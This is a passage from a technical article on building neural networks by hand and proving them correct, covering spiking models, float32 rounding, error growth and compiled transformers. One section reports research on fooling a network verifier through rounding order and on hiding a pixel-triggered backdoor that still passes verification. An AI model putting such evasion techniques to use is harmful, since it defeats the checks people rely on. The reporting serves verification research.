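where positions before the start of a list wrap around to its end. To remember a 2 followed by a 7, Spaun stores TWO ⊛ P₁ + SEVEN ⊛ P₂. Reversing the operation for P₂ gives something close to SEVEN, plus a remainder from the other item, and the model picks the digit that matches best. Longer lists leave larger remainders. The method is therefore approximate even before neurons are involved.

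The 2012 model with eight tasks recognised 94% of handwritten digits it had not seen before, compared with about 98% for people. On a pattern-completion task based on an intelligence test, it had an adjusted score of 88%, compared with 89% for people. In a memory test with lists of different lengths, 17 of the 22 human averages fell within the model's 95% confidence intervals. Eliasmith reports that Spaun 2.0 recognises characters as accurately as people do and can sort colour images into a thousand categories.

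These results are impressive for a model built almost entirely from spiking neurons, but they are far from verification by construction. There is no formula for recognising handwriting, so the researchers trained the visual system on images. They wanted the model to forget list items as people do, so some wrong answers are part of the target. They also drew the neurons' parameters at random for each copy of Spaun, so a numerical certificate for one copy would not apply to another. A grid check of a general function of the 50 numbers that represent an image would take more than 10¹⁴² points.

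### Recent uses

Current work with the framework includes smaller models whose equations are known in advance. *Efficient and robust control with spikes that constrain free energy* (2026) describes using Nengo to turn a controller's differential equations directly into a spiking network. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses populations of 100 to 300 neurons to compute the nonlinear functions inside a vehicle's controller, and compares the vehicle's position and engine commands with those from a conventional numerical controller. Such comparisons are much closer to checking a specification than Spaun's scores, although a simulated run covers only the situations that arise in it. Researchers also continue to model human thought. *A Spiking Neural Model of the Mental Lexicon* (2026), for example, concerns how people store and retrieve words.

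Stöckel's thesis extends the framework to neurons whose branches, called dendrites, combine inputs nonlinearly. Because the inputs interact before they reach G, the output no longer has to be a sum g(x) + h(y), even if x and y come from separate populations. For some functions, a single layer of these neurons had much lower errors than larger multilayer networks. The thesis also covers memory over time, and its methods are related to the Legendre Memory Unit, a component of trained networks.

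### Programming a recurrent network without samples

A reservoir computer is a recurrent network with random, fixed internal connections. Engineers normally run it on recorded signals and fit only the output weights. Kim and Bassett (2022), in *A Neural Programming Language for the Reservoir Computer*, calculate these weights without recorded signals or simulation. They expand each neuron's state as a power series in the inputs and the inputs' rates of change, write the desired output in the same terms, and solve for output weights that make the coefficients match. The Neural Engineering Framework instead matches values at sample points.

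Two neurons without feedback are enough to show the difference. Their activation function is tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve. Near x = 0, the sum tanh(0.5 + x) + tanh(0.5 − x) is approximately 0.924 − 0.727x². Rearranging gives

x² ≈ [0.924 − tanh(0.5 + x) − tanh(0.5 − x)] / 0.727

With unrounded constants, the right side is 0.00995 at x = 0.1, which is nearly exact, but 0.66 at x = 1, where it should be 1. Matching coefficients is highly accurate near one operating point but can be inaccurate further away. A proved limit on the omitted terms of the series would give an error bound for a stated range of inputs.

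Kim and Bassett also feed the output back into the network so that it follows a chosen differential equation. For logic gates they use

dx/dt = ax³ + bx + z

with constants chosen so that x settles at 0.1 or −0.1, depending on z. These two values stand for true and false. If z is a scaled product of two such inputs, it is positive when they agree and negative when they differ, so the gate reports whether they match. Other products give the other common gates. Since x moves back towards 0.1 or −0.1 after a small disturbance, the gate can tolerate some error in its neurons. Kim and Bassett combined such gates into an adder and a one-bit memory, and programmed a version of the video game Pong. They also programmed one recurrent network to simulate another.

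For their matrix calculations and equation solving, they report a typical relative error of 1% or less, which again is not a worst-case bound. Beiran, Spencer-Salmon and Rajan (2023), in *A 'programming' framework for recurrent neural networks*, think the method could lead to fast, reliable and predictable networks, but note that it requires considerable expertise and that nobody had yet shown it to perform as well as training. They also leave open whether programming can guarantee that a network generalises to new inputs. When the target is a known equation, answering that question requires bounds on the terms left out of the series and on the errors that feedback returns to the network.

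## Proving that the running network matches the one on paper

Most proofs about constructed networks assume exact real numbers, but most networks run on float32 numbers, which have only 24 significant binary digits. Float32 can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but not the next one, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. The order of an addition can therefore change the answer:

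(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

A neuron may add hundreds of products, in an order that depends on the software and the chip. A proof about the running network has to cover every order the machine might use.

### Verifiers that ignored rounding

Programs that verify trained networks face the same problem, and researchers have used it to make one give wrong answers. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a small network around a neuron that computes ω − ω + 1 for some inputs. The network uses 64-bit numbers, which hold every whole number only up to 2⁵³, and ω is at least 2⁵⁴, so adding 1 to ω leaves it unchanged. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The researchers tested the network with MIPVerify, a verifier that should either prove a property or find a counterexample. MIPVerify leaves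 the arithmetic to a general-purpose solver, which can add in a different order and get 0. In all 8,500 settings they tried, and with each of three solvers, MIPVerify wrongly reported that no input would change the network's answer.

Weights that large are easy to spot, but an attacker can hide them by spreading ω over many layers, since fifty weights averaging about 2 can multiply to 2⁵⁴. When the researchers spread ω over 50 layers, MIPVerify still gave the wrong answer for more than 95% of the networks. They also showed how to attach such a circuit to a digit recogniser as a backdoor. A bright pixel in the top left corner switches on the backdoor, which can trigger any behaviour, yet the network passes verification as it did before.

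Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that networks nobody has tampered with have the same weakness. They took test images for which MIPVerify had proved that no small change would alter the classification, and darkened each one until the proof only just succeeded. They then used MIPVerify to find the nearby image that came closest to changing class, and altered its pixels by tiny random amounts. For 82 of 320 combinations of image and software, the running network's classification changed, although MIPVerify had proved that it would not. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. Such images are unlikely to occur by chance, but an attacker can search for them.

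Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argued in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough, because a correct bound on the exact network's output may not hold for the output a deployed network computes.

Rounding probably matters more for constructed networks than for trained ones. Zombori and colleagues point out that trained weights normally tolerate small changes. Constructions often subtract large, nearly equal numbers, as in the integer threshold ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t). At t = 16,777,216, float32 gives 0 for this threshold instead of 1. But someone constructing a network can choose weights that never need rounding.

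### When every order of addition is exact

Jia and Rinard suggested making all weights and values multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough, rounding each result to the nearest multiple removes any error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved a theorem for networks in which no error arises.

Every float32 number is a whole number times a power of two. A neuron's products and bias are therefore all whole multiples of some unit, such as 1/4. The theorem concerns the sum of their sizes, ignoring minus signs:

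M = |w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + … + |b|, measured in these units

If M is at most 2²⁴ for every neuron and every input in the domain, float32 computes the whole network exactly, whatever the order of addition.

Suppose a neuron has weights 0.5 and −0.75, a bias of 1.25, and inputs 6 and 3. Its terms are 3, −2.25 and 1.25, or 12, −9 and 5 quarters. Their sizes add up to 26 quarters, so M is 26. Every intermediate sum is then a whole number of quarters, from −26 to 26. Float32 holds all of these exactly, so the machine gets the right answer, 2, however it adds the terms. The terms 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 fail the condition, because their sizes add up to 33,554,433.

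ReLU causes no rounding, so the layer's outputs are exact multiples of the same unit. These outputs are the next layer's inputs, so the same argument applies to that layer.

Given the theorem, running a network on every input proves that it is right on every machine that meets the theorem's assumptions, not just on the machine and order of addition used in the test. The condition is easy to satisfy with small whole-number weights. Among the certified networks with a fixed domain, the largest M was about 2.1 million, an eighth of the limit.

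### Weights such as 0.01

The theorem doesn't help with a weight such as 0.01. This is not a binary fraction, so float32 stores it as 5,368,709/2²⁹. In units of 1/2²⁹, the sum of four such weights with inputs of 1 exceeds the limit.

For these networks, Bhattacharjee and colleagues bound the rounding error one layer at a time. Let h be the exact outputs of the previous layer and ε the bound on their errors. The bound for the next layer is

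ε′ = |W|ε + γ(|W|(|h| + ε) + |b|)

where |W| and |b| are the stored weights and biases without their signs. The first term is the old error after it passes through the weights, and the second is the new rounding error. If a neuron adds n terms, including its bias, γ is nu/(1 − nu) with u = 2⁻²⁴, which is almost exactly n/2²⁴.

One of their networks takes a Roman numeral and outputs its value divided by 100. Its last layer adds 33 terms. If the absolute values of these terms add up to 40, as they might for a numeral near 4,000, the rounding error from adding them is at most about 33 × 40/2²⁴ = 0.00008, or 0.008 after multiplying the output by 100. The researchers calculated this bound for each of the 3,999 numerals. Even with the error from storing the weights included, the total never exceeded 0.0088. An error below 0.5 cannot change the nearest whole number, so rounding gives the correct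 value for every numeral.

The bound is looser for a network that computes US income tax for 2024. In exact arithmetic, the network is within about two cents of the official schedule for every income up to $2 million. Rounding raises the guaranteed limit to $1.90. Most of the increase comes from a switch between single and joint filers, which adds 30 to a number and then subtracts 30. The network measures income in units of $100,000, and float32 numbers just below 30 are about 0.0000019 apart, which is 19 cents. The largest error the researchers measured at whole-dollar incomes was 18 cents, far below the guaranteed limit, but only the guarantee covers every income and every order of addition.

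### Covering every input with a small check

An exact running network still needs a check against its specification, and most of the domains are far too large to test every input. The card-number network applies the Luhn rule, which catches typing errors. The rule doubles every second digit, starting with the first, and adds the two digits of any result above 9. A number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10. The digits of 5926, for example, contribute 1, 9, 4 and 6, which add up to 20, so the number is valid.

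Each digit contributes between 0 and 9, so sixteen digits have a total between 0 and 144. The hidden neurons all compute this total and differ only in their biases. Two card numbers with the same total therefore produce the same values in the rest of the network, and there are only 145 possible totals.

The checking program has to establish this from the actual weights. It goes through the number one digit at a time and lists every distinct combination of the hidden neurons' sums so far and the remainder that the Luhn rule requires. There are 10 combinations after one digit, 19 after two and 145 after sixteen. Extending each list by the ten possible next digits takes about 11,000 steps in total, whereas testing every card number would mean running the network on 10¹⁶ inputs. The program then computes the network's output for each of the 145 final combinations and compares it with the rule.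 If a wrong weight made one digit contribute too much, some sums would not match their remainders, and the comparison would expose any resulting wrong answers.

This check uses exact whole numbers. The values of M in the two layers are at most 289 and 44,405, so the check's result also holds for the float32 network. The whole calculation took about a tenth of a second.

Other networks allow different shortcuts:

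| Network | What the check examines | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic unit | all 327,680 inputs | five operations on every pair of numbers |
| Internet routing | 2²⁰ patterns of the 20 address bits that matter | all 2³² addresses |
| Sudoku | every weight, against a known pattern | all 9⁸¹ filled grids |
| Gene finder | 3 internal states with 64 possible inputs each | DNA of any length |
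| Income tax | every point where the slope can change | all incomes up to $2 million |

The Sudoku network has one hidden neuron for each digit in each row, column and box, or 243 in total. Each neuron computes ReLU(1 − count), where count is the number of times its digit appears in its nine cells, so it outputs 1 if the digit is missing and 0 otherwise. If no digit is missing from nine filled cells, each appears exactly once, so the grid is valid exactly when all 243 neurons output zero. Once a program has confirmed that the weights follow this pattern, the counting argument proves the network correct for all of the roughly 2 × 10⁷⁷ filled grids.

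The gene finder reads DNA three letters at a time and keeps track of whether it is inside a gene. The checking program started from the gene finder's initial state and tried all 64 three-letter combinations in every state it reached. It found only three states. All 192 transitions lead to one of these three, so checking the output for each transition covers sequences of any length. A similar single-step argument covers the shortest-path and maze networks.

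### Fifteen networks and thirty new specifications

Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 of their 15 networks as exact, each in about a minute or less. They could certify one of these, the calendar network, only after correcting a constant that the language model had written from memory as 4 instead of 5. The tax network instead has an error bound of $1.90. The remaining two networks decode noisy messages and detect motion in random dots. These tasks have no exact answer, so the researchers compared the networks with the best possible statistical rules and found almost no difference.

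The specification for the tic-tac-toe network requires only that it never lose. In 33 of 694 positions, the network gives two or more moves the same top score, and the program running it decides which to play. The check followed every tied move through 1,264 games and found no losses.

The researchers selected the 15 networks from a larger set as case studies, and say they cannot use them to estimate a success rate. To get a better idea of that rate, they generated 30 new specifications with random tables: ten check-digit rules, ten routing tables, five tax schedules and five calendars. A typical check-digit rule looks up each of eight digits in a separate table, multiplies each result by a given number, and requires the sum to be a multiple of 13. For each specification, a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a Python program that set the network's weights. The instructions allowed it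 to calculate constants from the specification but not to run the network or to fit or search for weights, and its first submission was final.

Twenty-five of the 30 submissions were exact regardless of the order of addition. None of the other five, the tax schedules, was exact to the cent. In one fixed float32 run over every whole-dollar income up to $2 million, their errors stayed below $0.12, within the $1 limit the researchers had set in advance. The layer-by-layer bound proved the $1 limit for only one of the five.

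These are good results for first attempts, but they are weaker evidence of how the model would do on unfamiliar tasks. The random tables prevented the model from recalling a finished network, but it could still recognise the type of problem. The prompt also mentioned per-digit tables as an example of a permitted calculation, which hints at the solution for check digits. From 25 successes in 30, the researchers calculate a true success rate of at least 68% with 95% confidence. The calculation assumes the specifications are independent, although they come from only four families.

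Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller, open model, passed 23 of the 30 under the same rules, including the $1 tolerance for the tax schedules. It passed 25 when it could think for longer and correct errors that its scripts produced. It did well on everything except the calendars, where it passed none at first and one on the second attempt.

### Faults that random tests miss

The experiment with deliberately broken networks shows when a certificate is most useful. Of the 42 faults that tests on 20,000 random inputs missed (7.4% of the total), all but one were in two of the four networks:

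| Network | Broken versions | Missed by random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic unit | 186 | 0 |
| Day of the week | 172 | 1 |
| Routing | 158 | 29 |
| Card number | 51 | 12 |

Random tests are good at finding faults that affect many inputs, but they often miss faults that affect few. A fault in a route that depends on all 20 address bits affects about one address in a million, so 20,000 random tests have only a 2% chance of finding it. Only 969 of the 10¹⁶ card numbers have a total above 140, so random tests would almost never find a fault that affects only these. A programmer who knew the design could test the extreme totals deliberately. The certificates found every fault in the table.

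### Hardware settings and unsuitable inputs

The theorem assumes that the machine does every multiplication and addition in float32 or a wider format, rounds to the nearest number, and does not replace very small results with zero. Common ways of speeding up a network break these assumptions. Many programs can switch automatically to a 16-bit format, usually float16, which holds every whole number only up to 2,048, or bfloat16, which does so only up to 256. Some graphics cards also shorten float32 numbers to the TF32 format before multiplying matrices. Winograd convolution and Fourier-transform methods calculate different intermediate values, which the theorem does not cover.

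A network may still be correct under these settings, but the certificate no longer proves it. In some cases the network does fail. The shortest-path network, for example, goes wrong at the first link in both 16-bit formats. A file of weights alone doesn't show which settings the proof requires, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues publish an operating envelope for each network. It lists the required arithmetic, the permitted inputs, and a simple test that the calling program can run first.

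Like the hydrogen counter, the other networks give no warning when an input is unsuitable:

| Network | Unsuitable input | Output | Test to run first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | a date that does not exist | some weekday | validate the date |
| Sudoku | a grid with empty cells | "invalid" | count the filled cells |
| Gene finder | a letter other than A, C, G or T | "not in a gene" | check the letters |
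| Chess | a board with two white kings | possibly a false check | count the kings |

The tax network's design determines the income at which it starts to fail. The network contains the calculations for both single and joint filers, and turns off the wrong one by subtracting 30 units, or $3 million. This works only while income minus that calculation's standard deduction is below $3 million. The deduction for joint filers is $29,200, so for a single filer the joint calculation turns back on at $3,029,200. The researchers predicted that errors would start at exactly this income, and they did. A trained network would also fail somewhere outside its training range, but the exact point would be much harder to calculate.

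A better design accepts every input the caller can express. The arithmetic, routing and card-number networks come close, because any two 8-bit numbers, any address and any sixteen digits are valid inputs. But the card-number network expects each digit as ten numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so the proof does not apply if a learned component supplies values such as 0.6 and 0.4.

### A network and its proof in Lean

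Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved their theorem on paper and ran their checks with ordinary programs and z3. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the network, its arithmetic and the proof into Lean, so that one small program, Lean's kernel, can check the whole argument.

In TorchLean, the user writes the network once, as a graph of operations such as matrix multiplication and ReLU. TorchLean can interpret this graph with exact real numbers, float32 numbers or intervals. Verifiers normally receive a network that another program has exported, and the two programs may handle details differently, such as how a layer treats the edges of an image. If they do, a proof about the exported version applies to a slightly different network from the one that runs. Using the same graph to run and verify the network avoids this mismatch.

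TorchLean contains two descriptions of float32 arithmetic. One specifies the result bit by bit and can run as a program. The other calculates each operation exactly and then rounds, which is easier to reason about. George and colleagues proved that the two agree for the basic operations as long as no number overflows or becomes undefined. For a network with one hidden layer, they then divide the total error into three parts:

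total error ≤ approximation error + weight-storage error + rounding error

If a construction has a weight of 1/3, for example, the second term covers the difference between 1/3 and the nearest float32 number. Proving a bound on each term gives an error bound for the network in the bit-by-bit arithmetic.

This precision makes the calculations much slower. In an experiment with a neural controller, one stage took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, but 1,212 seconds in the bit-by-bit arithmetic.

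The verification results so far are modest. On 30 problems about small digit-recognition networks, interval arithmetic in Lean proved none, and a method that also tracks how values depend on each other proved six. An external optimiser found bounds that would prove 13, but George and colleagues trust these bounds only after Lean has checked them. For speed, they ran the Lean checks on these problems with built-in 64-bit numbers, which Lean's kernel cannot reason about, so even the six successful proofs rely on the computer's arithmetic being accurate enough.

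TorchLean also cannot prove that a particular chip follows its description of float32. Lean's kernel does not check TorchLean's optional GPU programs or the libraries they call, and some of these programs add numbers in an order that can vary from run to run. George and colleagues state as an assumption that the programs agree with the formal arithmetic, which they can test but have not proved. They have proved the translation from source program to graph only for a restricted class of programs, and networks from other software must still be imported.

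The theorem about M could remove part of this gap. If a network keeps M within 2²⁴, its output is the same for every order of addition, so a Lean proof about the network would not need to assume anything about the order a graphics card uses. The proof would still assume that the card performs each multiplication and addition according to the float32 standard.

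## How errors grow over many layers and steps

Errors pass from each layer to the next and from each step of a loop to the next. Whether the total stays small depends mostly on how much each layer enlarges the errors it receives.

### The basic rule

Suppose each layer adds an error of at most d, and enlarges any error in its input by a factor of at most L. If the original input is exact, the error after one layer is at most d. The next layer enlarges this to at most Ld and adds its own d. The layer after that enlarges both parts and adds d again. After k layers,

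total error ≤ d(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

For d = 0.000001, the limits are:

| L | 10 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0000065 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 1.1 | 0.000016 | 0.14 | 2.5 × 10³⁶ |

If L is below 1, the total never exceeds d/(1 − L). For example, within two metres of the target, the cart controller halves the distance at each step, so L is ½. If the network's command is wrong by up to 1 cm at every step, the cart's position is wrong by at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 cm, however long it runs.

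If L is 1, the errors add up. A memory for an arbitrary number needs L to be 1, because with a smaller L different stored numbers drift together, as in the spiking memory that returns 0.99x, and with a larger L they drift apart. Errors with random signs partly cancel, but a guarantee has to cover the case where they don't.

If L is above 1, a single tiny error can grow until the result is wrong. The tooth function in Yarotsky's construction has L = 2. Starting from 0.3, applying it repeatedly gives 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and so on. Float32 stores 0.3 as roughly 0.300000012, and this error doubles at each step even though every step is computed exactly. After 24 steps the computed value is 1 instead of 0.8, and from the next step on it is 0. Yarotsky's network for x² avoids this problem because it divides the output of the s-th tooth by 4^s, which more than cancels the doubling.

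Anyone with the weights can calculate a safe value of L for a layer by adding up the absolute weights going into each neuron and taking the largest total. Multiplying these values across layers can greatly overestimate how much errors grow. For the |x| network, the values are 1 for the hidden layer and 2 for the output layer, which gives an overall factor of 2, although taking an absolute value never enlarges an error. For twenty such networks in a row, the calculated factor is about a million, but someone who has the derivation can use the true factor, which is 1.

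### How soft attention leaks

In a compiled transformer, much of the new error d comes from the small shares of attention that softmax gives to the wrong positions. Suppose a head should read one position out of n, and that position's score is at least g higher than any other. The head multiplies all scores by a sharpness λ before the softmax. If the right position's term in the softmax is scaled to 1, every other term is at most e^(−λg). There are n − 1 of them, and the total is at least 1, so the share that goes to wrong positions is

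leak ≤ (n − 1)·e^(−λg)

Loom, the transformer that works as a small processor, has λ = 10 and n = 1,024. The right ten-entry address scores 10 and the nearest wrong one scores 8, so g = 2. The leak is at most 1,023 × e^(−20), or about 0.0000021. If the stored values lie between −1 and 1, the output is wrong by at most twice the leak. Copying a value from position to position about 24,000 times could therefore produce an error of 0.1.

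The actual leak in Loom is about a hundred times smaller, because only ten addresses differ from the right one in exactly one entry. Unusually, the position that requests an instruction scores as highly against itself as against the instruction, so each gets about half the attention. The feed-forward part of the same layer accounts for this halving.

For a fixed sharpness and gap, attention fails once the input is long enough. With λ = 1 and g = 2, if all the wrong positions score exactly 2 lower, the right one gets 51% of the attention among 8 positions but only 0.7% among 1,024. To keep the leak below δ, a designer needs

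λ ≥ ln((n − 1)/δ)/g

With g = 2, each tenfold increase in length adds about 1.15 to the required sharpness λ. A million positions would need λ = 13.4 to match Loom's limit of 0.0000021. Longer addresses don't help, because the scores of two addresses that differ in one entry still differ by only 2.

Errors in the addresses make the leak worse. If the entries of a query shrink from 1 to 0.9, the gap falls to 1.8 and the limit on the leak rises more than sevenfold. Replacing softmax with a rule that picks the highest score can remove the leak. Turkcan's version for a programmable chip finds the two highest scores and gives the higher one all the attention, or splits it equally between them if they are less than 1 apart. This rule gave the same results as softmax on all 111 of Loom's tests.

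A leak is also harmless if the network rounds the result afterwards. The noisy-message decoder of Bhattacharjee and colleagues compares a signal with 16 possible codewords, using a sharpness of 30. If the best match leads by more than ln(15)/30 (about 0.09), it gets over half the weight. The decoder then rounds each bit to 0 or 1, so the remaining leak cannot change the answer.

### Restoring exact values

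Rounding at regular intervals is an old method for making long computations reliable. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952), a set of lectures published in 1956, covers machines whose parts sometimes fail at random. Suppose a circuit stores one bit by passing it round a loop, with a 1% chance of flipping it on each pass. After 100 passes, the bit has a 57% chance of being right, and that chance keeps falling towards 50% with further passes.

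Von Neumann's solution was to carry each signal on a bundle of many lines. If nearly all the lines are active, the signal means yes, and if nearly none are, it means no. Logical operations can still increase the errors. For example, a majority vote among three bundles of five lines, with four, four and no lines active, may produce a bundle with only three active. He therefore added "restoring organs", which take lines three at a time in random combinations and output the majority. If a fraction α of the lines is active, the fraction afterwards is about

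3α² − 2α³

A level of 0.9 becomes 0.97, then 0.998, then 0.99998. A level of 0.1 moves towards 0 in the same way.

The restoring parts can fail too, so restoration works only if they repair more damage than they cause. Von Neumann calculated that in the simplest arrangement, which runs three copies of a circuit and takes a majority vote, each part must fail less than one time in six. With a failure rate of 1%, repeated voting keeps the error rate at about 1.03%. At one in six or above, every signal eventually becomes as likely to be wrong as right. In unreliable machines generally, stored information decays and "must be actively maintained" (Gács, 1986).

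A neural network's errors are usually small deviations in every value instead of random failures, so it can restore values perfectly. For a value v that should be 1 or −1, one suitable formula is

2·[1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(v + ½))] − 1

For v = 0.93, the inner ReLU gives 1.43, the outer ReLU gives 0, and the result is exactly 1. For v = −0.95, the result is exactly −1. Even with float32 rounding, the formula maps any v of at least ½ to 1 and any v of at most −½ to −1. L is zero in these ranges, so the formula removes all of the earlier error.

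Loom's last layer also corrects the memory and the program counter, using six thresholds per value to return anything within 0.1 of 1 or −1 to exactly 1 or −1. Layer 3 makes another correction just before the subtraction, because the three attention heads in layer 2 cause larger deviations.

Loom's corrections make a proof for any number of steps possible. If all values start a step at exactly 1 or −1, and the errors within that step stay below 0.1, the next step also starts with exact values, so errors don't accumulate from step to step. Turkcan has not published a bound showing that the errors stay below 0.1, so the evidence that the corrections are sufficient comes from Loom's tests.

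Restoration cannot repair a large error. A failed FIND instruction can leave a bit at 0, halfway between the two levels, with nothing to indicate which level is correct. If a value has drifted most of the way to the wrong level, restoration sets it to that level.

### Recurrent networks with limited and unlimited precision

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* that recurrent networks whose weights are fractions can simulate every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. About 1,000 neurons are enough to simulate a universal machine. The memory can be unlimited because, as *Turing computability with neural nets* describes, a single neuron's value can represent a whole stack, a list in which items are added and removed only at the top. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017)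 notes that a similar code can in principle store a text of any length in one value.

For example, a stack of bits can be written as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for a zero and the digit 3 for a one. A stack with 1 on top and 0 below it is encoded as 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. To remove the top item, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts 3, which leaves 0.25, the encoding of a stack containing only 0.

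In exact arithmetic this works for stacks of any height. But each item takes two binary digits, so float32 can hold only 12 items. Removing an item also multiplies any error by 4, so an error of one ten-millionth grows to more than 0.1 after ten removals. Restoration can't solve this for stacks of unlimited height, because the codes for tall stacks lie arbitrarily close together.

Omlin and Giles (1994) chose a more limited target, finite automata, in *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks with Sigmoid Discriminants*, which *Neural Computation* published in 1996. A finite automaton has a fixed list of states, moves between them as it reads each symbol, and accepts or rejects the input at the end. For instance, an automaton that checks whether a row of bits has an even number of ones needs only two states.

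Their network has one neuron for each state, plus an output neuron. For each transition, a weight of H switches on the neuron for the new state, and a weight of −H switches off the old one. Each weight takes effect only when the matching symbol arrives. The neurons use the sigmoid, a smooth activation function with values between 0 and 1. Ignoring small leaks from other neurons, an active neuron with value x passes on

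1/(1 + e^(−H(x − ½)))

to the next state's neuron. With H = 3, a value of 0.7 becomes 0.65, 0.61 and 0.58 on successive steps, and fades towards 0.5. With H = 8 it becomes 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97, and settles near 0.98, while low values settle near 0.02. The change happens at H = 4, where the slope at the midpoint, H/4, reaches 1. Close to the two stable levels with H = 8, each step shrinks an error to about a sixth of its size, so the restoration is part of the ordinary operation of the network.

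Because a sigmoid never reaches zero, inactive neurons still send a small signal to the others. Omlin and Giles proved that if H is large enough for the size of the automaton, active neurons stay above 0.5 and inactive ones below it for strings of any length. The network then accepts exactly the same strings as the automaton. For a random automaton with 100 states, the proof requires H = 13.8. In tests on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, networks for automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states made no mistakes once H was slightly above 6.

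H had to be larger when many states led to the same state on the same symbol, because more leaks then reached a single neuron. To guarantee correct answers for ever larger automata, H must grow without limit, much as λ must grow with the number of positions in attention. But H doesn't have to grow with the length of the string.

Later work generalised these results. *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets with Sigmoid Units* covers any continuous, bounded, strictly increasing activation function with positive values. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy of Second Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) gives a similar theorem for networks with limited precision.

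*Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) found that training can sometimes find such stable states, which Omlin and Giles had not claimed. When the researchers added noise to the neurons during training, the networks' values formed compact clusters, and the networks jumped between these clusters like an automaton changing state. Observing the clusters does not prove that a network stays within them on every string.

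Omlin and Giles's guarantee requires finite memory. An automaton with 1,000 states, for example, cannot check brackets nested arbitrarily deep. A designer who needs more memory can add neurons or positions, as Loom does, and still give each one only a few well-separated values.

### Discrete and continuous states

Restoration maps a range of values to one level. If only 1 and −1 are valid, changing 0.93 to 1 loses nothing. But if every number is valid, 0.93 might be correct, and changing it to 1 would then introduce an error.

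A designer can round a continuous value to a grid, as ordinary computers do. This protects a number that only has to stay the same, since each rounding returns it to the same grid point. Rounding can fail for a number that changes gradually. For example, a memory that starts at 0 and should rise by 0.3 per step never moves if it is rounded to the nearest whole number each time. A finer grid reduces the problem, but each rounding can still add an error, and these errors accumulate according to the basic rule.

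Discrete targets can be sensitive to mistakes. In the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells changes according to a fixed rule about each cell's neighbours, and one wrong cell can eventually alter much of the board. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked a network for this rule on all 512 patterns of a cell and its eight neighbours. Every output was exactly 0 or 1 and correct, so the board stays exact from one generation to the next and the network can repeat the rule indefinitely. In contrast, a network that repeats the tooth function fails within 25 steps because of a rounding error in its input.

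Errors on continuous targets can stay bounded over many steps if L is below 1, as with the cart. But the state then gradually loses information about where it started. This is useful for a controller, but a memory needs to keep that information.

### Proof by induction over steps

The shortest-path network of Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows how a small check can cover any number of steps. The network finds the distance from a starting point to every other point in a graph whose links have whole-number lengths from 1 to 5. It stores a "closeness" for each point, which begins at 4,096 for the starting point and 0 for all others. In each round, the network takes the closeness of each of a point's neighbours and subtracts the length of the connecting link. If the largest result exceeds the point's own closeness, it becomes the point's new closeness.

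Suppose a link of length 2 joins the start to point A, and a link of length 3 joins A to B. After one round, A has closeness 4,094. After two, B has 4,091. Subtracting these from 4,096 gives the right distances, 2 and 5.

The proof is by induction. Before the first round, each closeness is right for paths with no links. If each closeness is right for paths of up to t links, one more round makes it right for paths of up to t + 1, because the last link must come from a neighbour. For the induction to hold, the weights only have to make the update return the larger of two numbers. The researchers checked this for all 17 million pairs that can occur, which took about two seconds. The result covers graphs of any size, as long as the number of rounds is at least the number of points minus one.

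Taking a maximum has L = 1, so any errors would accumulate. But every value is a whole number and no sum of absolute terms exceeds 8,197, so by the float-safety theorem there is no rounding. Therefore d = 0, and the total error is zero after any number of rounds.

Closeness cannot fall below zero, so the network returns 4,096 for every distance greater than that. On a path whose links all have length 5, the 819th point is 4,095 from the start and the 820th is 4,100. The researchers predicted that the 820th would be the first wrong answer, and it was. With links of length 1, the network was right at 4,096 and wrong at 4,097, also as predicted. An output of 4,096 therefore means "4,096 or more". By the same theorem, float32 would allow a starting closeness of more than 8 million.

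Their maze network finds each cell's distance from a goal. At each step, it marks a free cell as reached if the cell is the goal, or if the cell or one of its neighbours was already reached. The distance is the number of steps it takes to reach the cell. Checking 80 local combinations covers mazes of every size, and float32 keeps all values exact for up to 1,398,101 steps. A trained network with the same design but four times the width got about 99% of cells right in 10 × 10 mazes, but less than 0.2% in 30 × 30 mazes.

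In float16, the constructed maze network fails much earlier. The researchers predicted that errors would begin between steps 512 and 700. In a corridor of 40 cells, errors began at step 684, and the researchers worked out the exact reason afterwards. The network calculates distances by subtracting running totals, one of which grows by 3 per step. After 683 additions, that total would be 2,049, the first whole number that float16 cannot represent. The totals keep growing after all the distances are settled, so stopping soon after step 40 would have avoided the failure.

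## Placing specified circuits inside trained models

An exact calculator is more useful inside a language model than on its own, because users can ask it questions in ordinary language and get explanations with the answers. This requires connecting a circuit that has a specification to learned weights that have none. An engineer can add a circuit and leave the learned weights unchanged (a graft), train the constructed weights further, or build a derived component into a network and train everything around it. The method determines how far the circuit is still guaranteed to meet its specification.

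### Why a trained model has no room for a circuit

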